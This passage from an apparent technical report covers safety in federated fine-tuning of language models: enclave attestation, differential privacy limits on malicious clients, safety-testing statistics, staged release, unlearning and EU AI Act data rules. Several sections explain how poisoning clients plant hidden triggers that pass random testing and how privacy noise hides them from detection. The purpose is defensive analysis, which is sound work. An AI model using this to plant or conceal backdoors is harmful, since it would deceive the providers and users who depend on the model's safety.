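The main difficulty is the amount of computation. MobileBERT, the filter in FedDetox, has 25 million weights and does very roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so filtering 1,000 requests of 50 tokens takes about 1.25 trillion multiplications. Fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights takes at least 14 billion multiplications per token, even with an adapter. IndexGuard's prototype proof covered a calculation with about 6,300 multiplications.

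General-purpose proofs are also much slower than proofs made for one kind of rule. When Lycklama and colleagues checked the size of 8,192 numbers, each with its own commitment, a general-purpose system took 610 seconds and a specialised one took 5.5 seconds. Proof systems for neural networks can narrow this gap, so an institution might be able to prove that it ran a small filter. Proving an entire fine-tuning run of a large language model in every round doesn't look practical today.

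Even a complete proof would take the data the client supplied as given. A malicious client could write examples that pass the filter, train on them as required and produce a valid proof.

### How an attested enclave works

An enclave avoids the cost of these proofs by running an ordinary program on protected hardware. Clients then have to trust the hardware instead of a mathematical proof. Google's confidential federated computations, which Eichner and colleagues describe, take these steps:

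1. Google publishes the source code with instructions for building the program. Anyone can build it and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does.
2. When the protected machine starts, the processor records the hash of the first software it loads. That software records the hash of the next layer, and so on up to the application. This is called measuring the code.
3. The processor signs the measurements together with an encryption key that the application has created. The signed report is the attestation.
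4. A phone downloads the attestation and an access policy, which lists every program that may process its data. If it accepts both, it encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads them.
5. A program called the ledger, which runs in its own enclave, holds the key for decrypting the data. When another program requests access, the ledger checks that program's attestation and releases the key only if the policy allows it.
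6. The ledger records each use and eventually deletes the key, which makes any remaining copies of the data unreadable.

For example, a policy might let one program select the relevant data and a second program sum it with added noise, and allow each to read the data only once. Without this limit, an operator could run the same sum with and without one person and subtract the results. The operator can't avoid the limit by restarting the ledger to erase its records, because restarting also destroys the key.

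The phone still needs a list of hashes to accept. Google can supply the list, and the phone can record what it accepted so that its owner can check later. But to find out whether Google had sent a different policy to a few people, someone would have to inspect every phone. A public log solves this problem if phones accept only programs and policies listed in it, because researchers can then see everything that any phone might accept. Eichner and colleagues added such a log to their design in March 2025.

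At that time, the system ran on AMD processors, and support for Intel processors was planned. Phones could send either the results of database queries or model updates they had computed themselves. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* describes a system in which clients check the program's settings as well as its code. This matters for safety because the same code could run with a much weaker privacy setting.

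### Running a safety filter inside an enclave

An enclave could run the filters that are too large for a phone. According to *ExclaveFL* (2024), an enclave can extend from the main processor to an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, with the traffic between them encrypted. A machine with an H100 has enough memory for Llama Guard 3. Clients would upload encrypted conversations, and the enclave would filter them and train on those that pass. Since the same machine does both, a client can't filter one dataset and train on another.

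However, a program that can find harmful messages can also report who wrote them. To prevent this, the access policy would have to restrict what leaves the enclave. It could allow a noisy count of all flagged messages and a model trained with differential privacy, but no message, client name or individual result. It should also include the hash of the filter's weights. Otherwise the operator could replace a filter for violent threats with one for political opinions, and use the count to measure how common those opinions are.

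These restrictions would make it hard to turn the filter into a surveillance tool without anyone noticing. An operator that wanted the names of flagged users would need a new policy, which would appear in the public log. Messages uploaded under the old policy would stay protected because the ledger would not release their keys.

If the enclave also checked updates, for example with the *Safe-FedLLM* probe, the operator wouldn't learn which clients the enclave had excluded, so it couldn't investigate or ban them. The enclave could send each excluded client an encrypted warning that only that client can read, so that a hospital unaware of a problem could look for it in its own records.

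Publishing a filter's hash proves which filter is running, but it doesn't show what the filter flags. Nobody can work that out by reading eight billion weights the way a programmer reads source code. Outsiders would need access to the weights to test the filter on their own examples, and someone would have to monitor the log.

### Weaknesses of enclaves

**Attacks on the hardware.** Eichner and colleagues left physical attacks out of scope, partly because they require great skill. In 2025, however, researchers broke the protection of several current enclaves by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make any program look like the approved one, and the client's checks can't detect the substitution. Side channels can leak data even without physical access.

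Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody compromises the rest of the system. This is reassuring against outside attackers, but if clients distrust the operator itself, only the hardware protects them. A consortium of hospitals could reduce the risk by having an independent company house the machines. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining enclaves with secure multiparty computation, which splits a calculation between several parties, so that one broken enclave would not expose everything.

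**Trust in the chip maker.** Clients accept an attestation because the manufacturer vouches for the key that signed it. If the manufacturer made a mistake, or a government forced it to sign a false key, clients couldn't tell. The same flaw would affect every federation that used the chip.

Clients also have to trust the software on their own devices. The code that checks the attestation is part of an app, and an update could make it accept any attestation. Google publishes its device code, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the surrounding apps may be proprietary or impossible for outsiders to rebuild exactly. When the same company supplies the phone's software and runs the server, users have to trust that company for both.

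**False client data.** The attestation in Google's system covers the server but not the phones, where suitable hardware isn't widely available. A malicious client can therefore upload invented conversations or an altered update, and the enclave will process them as promised. If the enclave receives the conversations themselves, it can filter out openly harmful ones, which a server that receives only updates can't do. But it can't verify that a conversation took place.

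## Limiting any client's influence with differential privacy

A client that invents its data can still satisfy a size limit, pass a safety filter and upload to a genuine enclave. Differential privacy limits how much any one client, including this one, can change the result of training. Its main purpose is to stop the finished model from revealing a client's data, but it also limits how much a client can do to make the model unsafe.

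### The definition

Differentially private training is random. The same clients with the same data can produce different models, because the procedure adds noise. Let D and D′ be two federations that differ only in that one of them has an extra client. A training procedure M has client-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

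The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, one client can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions, and the guarantee is called pure when δ = 0. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes ε = 10 as reasonable and ε = 1 as strong for machine learning, provided δ is small.

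Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish this client-level guarantee from instance-level privacy, where D and D′ differ in a single training example. They consider client-level privacy the usual choice for phones and instance-level privacy more suitable for institutions. The choice matters a great deal for safety because instance-level privacy limits the effect of three harmful records that a hospital has overlooked, but counts a malicious hospital's 1,000 harmful records as 1,000 changes rather than one.

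### Clipping and noise in a round

To limit a client's influence, the procedure shortens any update u that is longer than a fixed length C, called the clip norm. It then adds up the updates, adds random noise and divides by the number of clients m:

w_new = w_old + (1/m) · ( Σᵢ uᵢ · min(1, C/‖uᵢ‖) + noise )

With C = 5, an update of length 20 shrinks to length 5, and one of length 3 stays as it is. The noise is an independent Gaussian value for each weight, with standard deviation z·C, where z is called the noise multiplier. Every client counts equally here, so a client can't gain influence by claiming to have more data.

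Google's Gboard keyboard uses the largest known system of this kind. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes rounds with 6,500 phones, a noise multiplier of 7 and, for British English, a clip norm of 5. With these settings, one phone can add at most 5 to the sum in any direction, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 35. Averaging over the 6,500 phones reduces that standard deviation to about 0.005 per weight.

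Rounds with more clients can use more noise without making the model less accurate. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average was nearly the same, and so was the accuracy of the models, but the larger rounds used 13 times as much noise to hide each phone's contribution. A consortium of 20 hospitals would need a multiplier of about 0.02 to keep the noise in its average that low, which would hide almost nothing about each hospital's contribution.

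Privacy also weakens each time a client takes part. Many methods calculate the total privacy loss by assuming that the server picks clients at random, which it can't do when phones are available only some of the time. Gboard uses DP-FTRL, which doesn't need this assumption. It adds noise to the running total of all updates, and its privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. For the British model, a timer on each phone kept it from participating again for 72 hours. Over 980 rounds, no phone could contribute more than four times, with at least 226 rounds between contributions.

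### Who adds the noise

The definition doesn't specify who adds the noise. The table compares three common arrangements for 6,500 clients, each with enough noise to give every client the protection of a noise multiplier of 7.

| | Who adds the noise | Noise from each client | Noise in the sum | Who could see the exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server or an enclave | None | 7C | The server or the enclave's program |
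| Distributed | All clients together, with secure aggregation | 0.087C | 7C | Nobody |
| Local | Every client on its own | 7C | 564C | Nobody |

If 6,500 clients each add local noise independently, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is √6,500 ≈ 81 times larger than if the same noise were added once to the sum. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) considers client-level privacy with local noise impractical at present for large populations of phones. Distributed noise avoids this increase because each client adds only a share of the noise, but it relies on clients adding their shares. If a tenth of them don't, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 5%.

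In 2023, the server added the noise when training Gboard's models. Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation for two of them, so the server saw only sums of users' updates. Those sums were still exact, so users had to trust Google to add the noise.

Google has since moved Gboard's training into its enclave system, so outsiders can check that the program adds the noise (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). The server collects all the data before training starts, which lets it use every phone's data equally often and space out the uses of each phone's data as far as possible. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard's models now train faster and are more accurate, with smaller privacy parameters than before.

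A crash can weaken the privacy guarantee if the program then repeats a round whose result it has already released. The repeated round would draw new noise, and anyone with both results would know more than the guarantee allows. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. The system lets it resume from a state saved after round 200 or later, but not from one saved before the last release.

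### A limit on what attackers can achieve

The definition applies to every set of results, so E can be the set of all unsafe models. Let p be the probability that training produces an unsafe model when no attackers take part. With pure privacy, adding one attacker raises this probability to at most e^ε · p. Adding another multiplies the limit by e^ε again, so for k attackers it is

e^(kε) · p

Suppose ε = 1 and p = 1%.

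| Attackers | Highest probability of an unsafe model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | No limit |

For five attackers the formula gives 148%, which rules nothing out. Applying the definition to the safe models instead gives a limit of 99.3%, which is no more useful. If δ isn't zero, the limit for three attackers rises by about 11δ, which is negligible at Gboard's δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

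This result holds for any attack, including one that nobody has thought of. It also covers hidden triggers, even if the server doesn't know the trigger phrase. Suppose that, without attackers, a particular secret phrase would make the model harmful in only one in a million training runs. With ε = 1, ten attackers who chose that phrase could raise the probability to at most 2.2%.

However, these percentages are the chance that training produces an unsafe model, not the share of harmful requests that the model answers. With a 20% limit, at most one training run in five would produce an unsafe model, but that model might answer every harmful request. Xie and colleagues prove a similar limit for the average share of harmful answers over all possible runs. If that average is 1%, three attackers can raise it to about 20% at most. But a federation usually trains its model only once, and that run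 may be much worse than the average.

The limit is also relative to p, so it assumes that the system is safe without attackers. If ordinary client data weakened the refusals enough to make the model unsafe in half of all runs, a single attacker would push the limit past 100%. Clients who unknowingly hold harmful material also count towards k, so if they make up a fifth of the federation, k is far too large for the limit to be useful.

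Nobody can easily measure p either. To distinguish a 1% probability from, say, 3%, a developer would have to train the model hundreds of times with clients known to be honest.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition under which attackers cannot change a classifier's preferred answer. With pure privacy, it holds for any number of attackers below

K = ln(a / b) / (2ε)

where a and b are the probabilities that the classifier gives its first and second choices, averaged over all possible training runs. As an illustration, treat a chat model as choosing between refusing and complying, with average probabilities of 95% and 5%. For ε = 1, K is 1.47, so refusal remains the preferred answer with one attacker, but there is no guarantee for two. For ε = 0.1, K is 14.7, enough for 14 attackers if the averages stay the same. They may not, because more noise makes a model less accurate and less confident.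 In their experiments on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues accordingly found that moderate privacy protected predictions best.

### What Gboard's parameters would guarantee

Google's published values of ε vary widely. The first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, had ε = 8.9 in 2022. By February 2024, Xu and Zhang had reported more than 30 models with values from 0.994 to 13.69, all with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. To reach the lowest value, for a model in Brazil, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) lists later models with values between 4.84 and 11.58, and reports that all of Gboard's federated language models had differential privacy by May 2025.

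At most of these values, the limit e^(kε) · p is useless even for a single attacker. With one attacker, the factor e^(kε) is 126 at ε = 4.84 and about 880,000 at ε = 13.69.

This is partly because ε is a poor summary for the purpose. Google calculates it for exceptions of one in ten billion, which is far stricter than a statement about a 1% risk requires. It also reports another number, ρ, which comes from a related definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. That definition limits the difference between the two distributions of results without fixing a single δ. By a standard inequality, the probability of an unsafe model with k attackers is then at most

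exp( −( √ln(1/p) − k·√ρ )² )

as long as k·√ρ is smaller than √ln(1/p). For p = 1% and ρ = 0.29, the square roots are 2.146 and 0.539, so the limit for one attacker is exp(−1.607²) ≈ 7.5%. The table applies both formulas to one attacker and p = 1%.

| Gboard model | ε | ρ | Limit from ε | Limit from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.994 | – | 2.7% | – |
| English | 4.84 | 0.29 | None | 7.5% |
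| Spanish, Argentina | 5.73 | 0.392 | None | 9.9% |
| Spanish, Spain (2022) | 8.9 | 0.81 | None | 21% |
| Spanish, Mexico | 11.58 | 1.39 | None | 39% |

For the English model, the limit from ρ is 32% with two attackers and 76% with three. With four, ρ gives no limit. Gboard's parameters would offer some protection against a few rogue phones, but not against an organised group. Each device counts as a separate attacker in the formula, so one person with ten phones counts as ten attackers, however many honest phones take part.

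In the 2023 system, however, even these limits would hold only for attackers that follow the rules. In Xu and colleagues' algorithm, each phone clips its own update, and a timer on the phone keeps it from taking part too often. They state that the privacy guarantee covers "all well-behaved clients". This is enough for privacy, since a client that breaks the rules mainly exposes its own data. But a malicious client can skip the clipping and send an update of any size, and the noise then no longer limits its influence. Xie and colleagues avoid this by assuming a trusted server that does the clipping, which secure aggregation rules out unless clients prove the size of their updates.

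An enclave can also enforce the differential privacy rules. In Daly and colleagues' system, phones upload data instead of updates, so the program in the enclave clips the updates and controls how often each upload is used.

### Why noise hides attackers

The uses of privacy described so far also help with safety, but noise makes attackers harder to find when the server looks for them by comparing updates that already contain it. With local noise, the server can only compare noisy updates, because clients add the noise before sending them.

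Suppose clients send an adapter of 262,144 weights with a clip norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. The squared distance between two noisy updates is then about 524,000, and it varies randomly by about 1,450 either way. The real difference between the updates contributes at most 4, so Krum would choose almost at random.

A probe given the exact direction that separates malicious updates from honest ones would do better, because the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 1. Even if honest and malicious updates were as far apart as clipping allows, the probe would misclassify about 16% of clients in a single round. With a noise multiplier of 7, it would misclassify 44%, which is close to guessing.

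How much this costs is the subject of a theorem by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. It makes these assumptions:

- There are n clients with m examples each. Up to f of them, fewer than half, are malicious and may send anything. The server doesn't know which ones they are.
- The server follows the protocol but may try to learn about the data.
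- Each honest client protects its individual examples with (ε, δ)-differential privacy in everything it sends. Clients don't communicate with one another.
- The honest clients' data may differ, but the average squared distance between their gradients and the honest mean is at most G².

The error is the amount by which the model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee an error below

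d / (ε²·n·m²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε²·m²) + (f/n) · G²

where d is the number of weights. Each term has its own cause:

- **d / (ε²·n·m²)** is the cost of privacy alone. It grows with the size of the model and shrinks as clients join or gather more examples.
- **(f/n) · 1 / (ε²·m²)** is the extra cost of wanting privacy and robustness together. It disappears if there are no attackers, and more data per client reduces it, but extra clients don't if the share of attackers stays the same.
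- **(f/n) · G²** is the cost of robustness alone. When honest clients differ, attackers can pass for unusual honest ones, and neither more data nor weaker privacy helps.

For a large model, the joint term is small: with 262,144 weights and ten attackers, the privacy term is about 26,000 times as large. But this depends on the aggregation rule. In the known guarantees for the coordinate-wise median, the joint term is multiplied by the number of weights, which would make it ten times the privacy term.

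Allouah and colleagues come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible error. If f of the n clients are attackers, their rule examines every group of n − f clients and averages the updates from the group whose updates vary least in their most variable direction. With 100 clients and ten attackers, there are about 17 trillion groups, which is too many to examine in practice, so the result is only theoretical.

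The theorem is also less general than it looks. Its proof is for the simple task of estimating a mean, and it requires a very small ε, less than 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 examples each. Allouah and colleagues note that another technique could remove this condition but would give a slightly weaker bound. Their matching guarantee is for bowl-shaped losses, which language models don't have, although they prove a separate guarantee for other losses.

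Privacy and robustness conflict here because the server is curious. Allouah and colleagues cite other research showing that the two help each other when a trusted server sees the exact updates and only the published model needs protection. Differential privacy can therefore limit attackers when the server is trusted but hide them when it is not. An enclave can exclude suspicious clients and then add the noise, provided the privacy calculation also accounts for the exclusions.

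### Noise that cancels between clients

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CafCor, a method that reduces the conflict without a trusted server. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random seed before training and uses it in each round to generate noise that cancels between them, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client can also add a little independent noise. A single message is then about as noisy as with local noise, but most of the noise cancels in the average.

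Unlike in secure aggregation, the server works with the separate messages, so it can still apply a robust rule. It finds the direction in which the messages vary most and reduces the weight of clients whose messages lie far out in that direction. It repeats this until it has removed enough weight, then uses the weighted average from the repetition with the least variation. Each repetition reduces at least one client's weight to zero, so the rule needs at most 2f repetitions.

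The next table compares how the privacy error grows in each arrangement, this time with client-level privacy. The last column is for 100 clients, five of them malicious, and ignores constants and logarithmic factors. The central and local rows are for federations without attackers.

| Arrangement | Error | Relative to central noise |
|---|---|---|
| Central noise | d / (n²·ε²) | 1 |
| CafCor | (f + 1)·d / (n²·ε²) | 6 |
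| Local noise | d / (n·ε²) | 100 |
| CafCor's noise with a trimmed mean | f·d / (n·ε²) | 500 |

The CafCor figure holds even if all the malicious clients give their seeds to the server. Replacing CafCor's aggregation rule with the trimmed mean removes the entire benefit, so the shared noise works only with a suitable rule.

In the experiments, 100 clients trained a small network to classify images. With five attackers that kept their seeds from the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, the same as training with central noise and no attackers. When the attackers shared their seeds with the server, accuracy on the digits fell by 8%. Training with local noise reached about 30% accuracy at most.

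The privacy in these tests was weak, with ε between 26.4 and 39.6. At these values, differential privacy's limit on the influence of a group of attackers is meaningless, and all the protection comes from the aggregation rule. The attacks aimed to make the classifier inaccurate, and an inaccurate classifier is easier to notice than a chat model that fluently answers harmful requests. CafCor would probably suit institutions better than phones, because if a client drops out, the noise it shares with the others no longer cancels.

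### Refusals and rare safety examples

There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether privacy noise weakens a model's refusals. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) and *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cover how to protect the data used for alignment, not what happens when clients later train an aligned model with noise. Gboard provides no evidence either, because its models have only 2.4 to 6.4 million weights and suggest or rank words, so they don't refuse requests in the first place.

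The noise added for differential privacy randomly changes the model's weights, which might damage its refusals along with other abilities. But noise and clipping also make the model learn less from its clients, which could preserve refusals that their data would otherwise weaken.

A useful experiment would fine-tune the same aligned model without protection, with clipping alone, and with clipping and noise, and compare refusals at equal task accuracy. If accuracy differed, a model trained with noise might look safer only because it had learned less. The experiment should also include harmless data.

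The effect on rare safety examples is easier to predict. Suppose one phone in 1,000 holds conversations that would teach the model to respond well to a particular kind of crisis. In a round of 6,500 phones, about 6.5 of them push the model toward that response, by at most 6.5C in total. With a multiplier of 7, the noise is 7C, so a single round reveals almost nothing. Over 100 rounds, the model could still learn the pattern, because the contributions could add up to 650C, while noise drawn independently each round would grow only to 70C.

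If only five phones in the federation hold such conversations, and each takes part twice, their updates add up to at most 10C, against the same 70C of noise. The model will learn almost nothing from them, just as it would from five attackers. Clipping may make this worse, because an example that the model handles badly tends to produce a large update, which clipping then shrinks.

A developer who already knows of such a crisis can avoid the problem by writing examples of it for the server's own safety training.

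## Testing, tracing and documenting a model trained on unseen data

When training ends, somebody has to decide whether to release the model. Under EU law, the organisation that does so is called the provider, and in a federation this is often the one that runs the server. The provider has never read the training data, but it can still test the finished model, release it gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It is much harder to remove one client's contribution or to document data that only the clients can read.

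### What a clean test result means

Suppose the provider gives the model 520 harmful requests, as many as AdvBench contains, and the model refuses all of them. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

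p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Requests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a failure rate of 0.57%, a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month would answer 57 of them unsafely. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 44% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

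The limit of 0.57% also depends on the 520 requests being independent and the judge recognising every unsafe answer. If the requests are really 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten alike, the provider has only 52 independent results and the limit is 5.6%. If the judge recognises only 80% of unsafe answers, the 0.57% limit rises to 0.72%.

A test result also becomes less reliable if the provider repairs the model and retests it until it passes. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 0.5% chance of passing the test without a failure. If the provider tests up to ten such versions and releases the first that passes, and the results are independent, the chance that it releases a model this bad is about 5%, so the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is now about 1%. Repair data that resemble the test requests make the result even less reliable,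 so the provider should keep a separate set of requests for the final test.

When the model fails some requests, the same reasoning gives a range for the true failure rate. Noh's FedAvg model with constitutional AI answered 20 of 520 requests unsafely, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5% to 6%. Differences of one or two percentage points between defences therefore mean little on a test of this size.

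### Rare inputs

These limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test. A provider that tests short, direct requests in English learns little about long conversations, other languages or hospital abbreviations. It can divide the test by topic, but then each topic gets fewer requests. With 20 requests on each of 26 topics, a perfect result on one topic still leaves an upper limit of 14% for that topic.

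Hidden triggers are the extreme case. Suppose a model gives harmful answers whenever a request contains a phrase that appears in one request in a million. The chance that any of 520 randomly chosen requests contains the phrase is about 0.05%, so the model will almost certainly pass the test. The test correctly measures a tiny average failure rate, but the attacker knows the phrase and can get a harmful answer every time by including it.

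More random testing helps little. The provider needs about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including a phrase that appears in one request in 10,000, and an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody else would write. The provider can also search for triggers, for example by optimising inputs to produce unsafe answers, but failing to find one doesn't give the kind of statistical limit that random testing does. The same applies to accidental failures, such as a wrong answer about one rare drug.

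### Testing on clients' devices

Clients can test the model on the kind of data it will handle in use, which the provider will never see. Each client sets aside some of its data before training, runs the new model on it and counts the failures. Secure aggregation can then give the server the total, and clients can add noise to their counts for differential privacy.

But the total can hide a problem at one client. If five hospitals each ask 200 questions and report a total of 40 failures, each may have had eight, or four may have had two each and the fifth 32, a failure rate of 16% against an average of 4%. To catch this, the hospitals could agree on a maximum failure rate and also report, through secure aggregation, how many of them exceeded it. The server would learn that one hospital had exceeded the maximum, but not which one.

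Someone also has to judge the model's answers in on-device tests. A hospital can ask its clinicians, but tests on a phone need an automatic judge, and the provider can't check private conversations for that judge's mistakes. Malicious clients can also report false results. A client that has planted a trigger would report that everything works, so on-device tests are better at finding accidents than attacks.

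### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the provider gives the new model to a small share of users first, then to more users if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 100,000 people each have ten conversations a day with an assistant that fails dangerously once in 10,000 conversations. Releasing it to all of them at once would cause about 100 dangerous failures a day, compared with about one if it were released to 1% of them.

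But the provider has to hear about that failure. If users report a tenth of the failures, the small group will produce a report only every ten days on average, and the provider would need to wait about 30 days for a 95% chance of receiving at least one. A two-day stage would therefore limit the damage, but the provider would learn little from it. Staging doesn't stop an attacker, who can wait until everyone has the model before using the trigger.

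If someone finds a failure, the provider can roll back to an earlier version. With LoRA, these versions take little space to store. A rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 4.2 million weights and takes up 8.4 MB at two bytes per weight, so the adapters from 100 rounds need less than 1 GB. The provider should store the test results with each version and record which version produced each answer, because otherwise it won't know how far to go back.

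Rollback also discards everything that honest clients have contributed since the restored version. If the harmful client took part from the first round, only the original model is free of its influence. Clients may also have kept copies of the harmful version, which can't be recalled unless the provider controls the software on their devices.

### Removing one client's contribution

A hospital may leave the federation, a patient may object to the use of their records, or the provider may discover that a client was malicious. Rolling the model back would also discard other clients' work, so researchers have developed federated unlearning, an attempt to remove one contribution and keep the rest. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) distinguishes between removing everything a client contributed, removing some of its examples, and removing a whole class of data.

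A party that holds all the data divides them into a forget set and a retention set. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which training raises the model's loss on the forget set, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A server in a federation has neither set. To remove a whole client, it can instead store the updates from every round and later use them to correct the model, according to the survey.

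For five hospitals, 100 rounds and the adapter above, these records take up about 4.2 GB. With 6,500 phones per round instead of five hospitals, they take up about 5.5 TB. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because a single update can reveal the text it was computed from. If the server keeps the updates for years, attackers have years to try to break in and recover that text.

Even complete records don't make the correction exact. Suppose three clients, whose updates count equally, train a single weight that starts at 0. In each round, each client's update moves the weight halfway towards the best value for that client, which is 10 for client A, 0 for B and 2 for C.

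- In round 1, the updates are 5, 0 and 1, so the weight rises by 2.
- In round 2, they are 4, −1 and 0, so it rises to 3.

A then leaves. Its share of the two changes was (5 + 4) / 3 = 3, and subtracting this from the weight gives 0. But if B and C had trained alone, the weight would now be 0.75. The results differ because B's and C's updates in round 2 partly corrected for A's influence, and those corrections are still in the model. Retraining without A avoids the problem, so researchers use a retrained model as the standard for comparison.

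With secure aggregation, the server can't even do the subtraction, because it has only the totals, 6 and 3, and doesn't know how much of each came from A. The method must either get the records from somewhere else or work without them.

**Records kept by the client.** In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a client that leaves encrypts its past contributions, and the server subtracts them from the encrypted total without reading them. The client marks its message as a removal, so the server knows who is leaving. The client has to keep records of its contributions, and the server needs some proof that these match what the client originally sent. Without this proof, a malicious client could present an arbitrary change to the model as its past contribution.

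**Training in reverse.** *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) describes a way to remove a client's influence from the model without stored records. The leaving client trains once more on its data and flips the sign of its update. It can do this on its own device and send the result in an ordinary round, so secure aggregation still works. In another version, only leaving clients take part in the round, so secure aggregation can't hide a client's update if it is the only one leaving.

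The size of the flipped update needs careful control. In the example, A's next update would normally be 3.5. If A sends −3.5 instead while B and C train as usual, the weight falls from 3 to about 1.2, close to the target of 0.75. If A does this again in another round, the weight falls to about −0.4, which is too low. The client also has to be available and still have the data. A client that the provider has expelled for an attack is unlikely to help.

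**Unlearning without the client.** *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) aims to unlearn without stored records or access to the data. It flips the signs of some of the model's weights, which breaks the coordination between layers, and then trains the model again to recover. The researchers report that it forgets better and more efficiently than earlier methods on three datasets and three model designs. In an aligned chat model, refusals might not recover along with the other abilities.

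In *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation*, Tran and Le (2026) do the unlearning on the server after a preparatory stage. They propose measuring the time to forget, which is how long a model takes to reach its best unlearning performance. They report that their method outperformed retraining on three datasets, presumably in speed or resource use, since the retrained model is the standard for how well a model has forgotten.

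Several unlearning methods now target language models with LoRA adapters. In *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025), the server removes the leaving client's largest contributions from the adapter, then trains a second network on pairs of adapters from before and after the removal. *Oblivionis* (2025) combines training and unlearning in one framework, so clients can ask for removal while the federation is still running.

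The most recent is *FIRM* (2026), which needs a single round. Some clients send updates that make the model forget the unwanted material, and others send a summary of which weights matter for what the model should keep, using the same kind of importance estimate as EWC. The server merges the two without seeing any data. FIRM was tested on models of up to eight billion weights from two families. It preserved more of the model's usefulness than rival methods at a similar level of forgetting on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and on a test based on the Harry Potter books. On TOFU, which uses invented authors, the result depended on the measure.

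These tests cover forgetting a known body of text. It is not yet known whether *FIRM* is robust to poisoned updates, false importance estimates and clients that drop out. The method is therefore better suited to an honest hospital that wants to withdraw than to a provider that wants to remove an attacker's hidden trigger.

*EFU* (2025) points out that existing unlearning methods reveal who wants to be forgotten and can't force the server to comply. Its encryption lets the server compute only the agreed combination of updates, so the server can't detect or skip a removal request. The method also adds training terms that disguise the resulting changes in the model. This protects the client's privacy, but it means the model can change substantially in a round that looks ordinary, so the provider doesn't know to test it again.

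Differential privacy reduces the need for unlearning. With strong client-level privacy, such as ε = 1, each client has little influence on the model, so there is little to remove when one leaves. This argument is weak at the higher values of ε that many real systems use. For a small consortium with no such guarantee, retraining without the client is still the most dependable option, provided the other members are willing to repeat their work.

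### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission publishes the AI Act with the 2026 amendments marked. The most important parts for federated training are *Article 10* on data for high-risk systems, *Recital 69* on privacy, and *Article 53* on general-purpose models.

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. These practices must cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how the data is labelled and cleaned. Providers must also examine the data for harmful bias and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

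Recital 69 of the EU AI Act accepts technology that brings algorithms to the data as a way of protecting privacy, but "without prejudice to the requirements on data governance". A provider that uses federated training still has to meet those requirements for data it cannot read.

Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria even if no single one does. For example, data from a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic can be representative together. But somebody has to assess the combination, and in a federation nobody sees it. The AEPD and EDPS say in their TechDispatch that the server can't compare one source with another, check the whole dataset or easily judge how credible each source is.

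The two authorities suggest some partial substitutes. The server can request statistics about the local datasets. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, could reveal duplicates by letting clients find the records they have in common without exchanging the rest. Clients can also check that they prepare their data in the same way, and rebalance unrepresentative data before training. Another idea is to judge data by how much they change the model, but the authorities cite conflicting evidence on whether a larger change is a good or a bad sign.

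The table shows how the provider and its clients could divide the work of documentation.

| Topic in Article 10 | What the provider can document itself | What it needs from clients |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices and assumptions | The base model, the training method and what the data should represent | Any local departures from the plan |
| Origin and original purpose | Who the clients are and which data it asked them to use | A signed description of each source |
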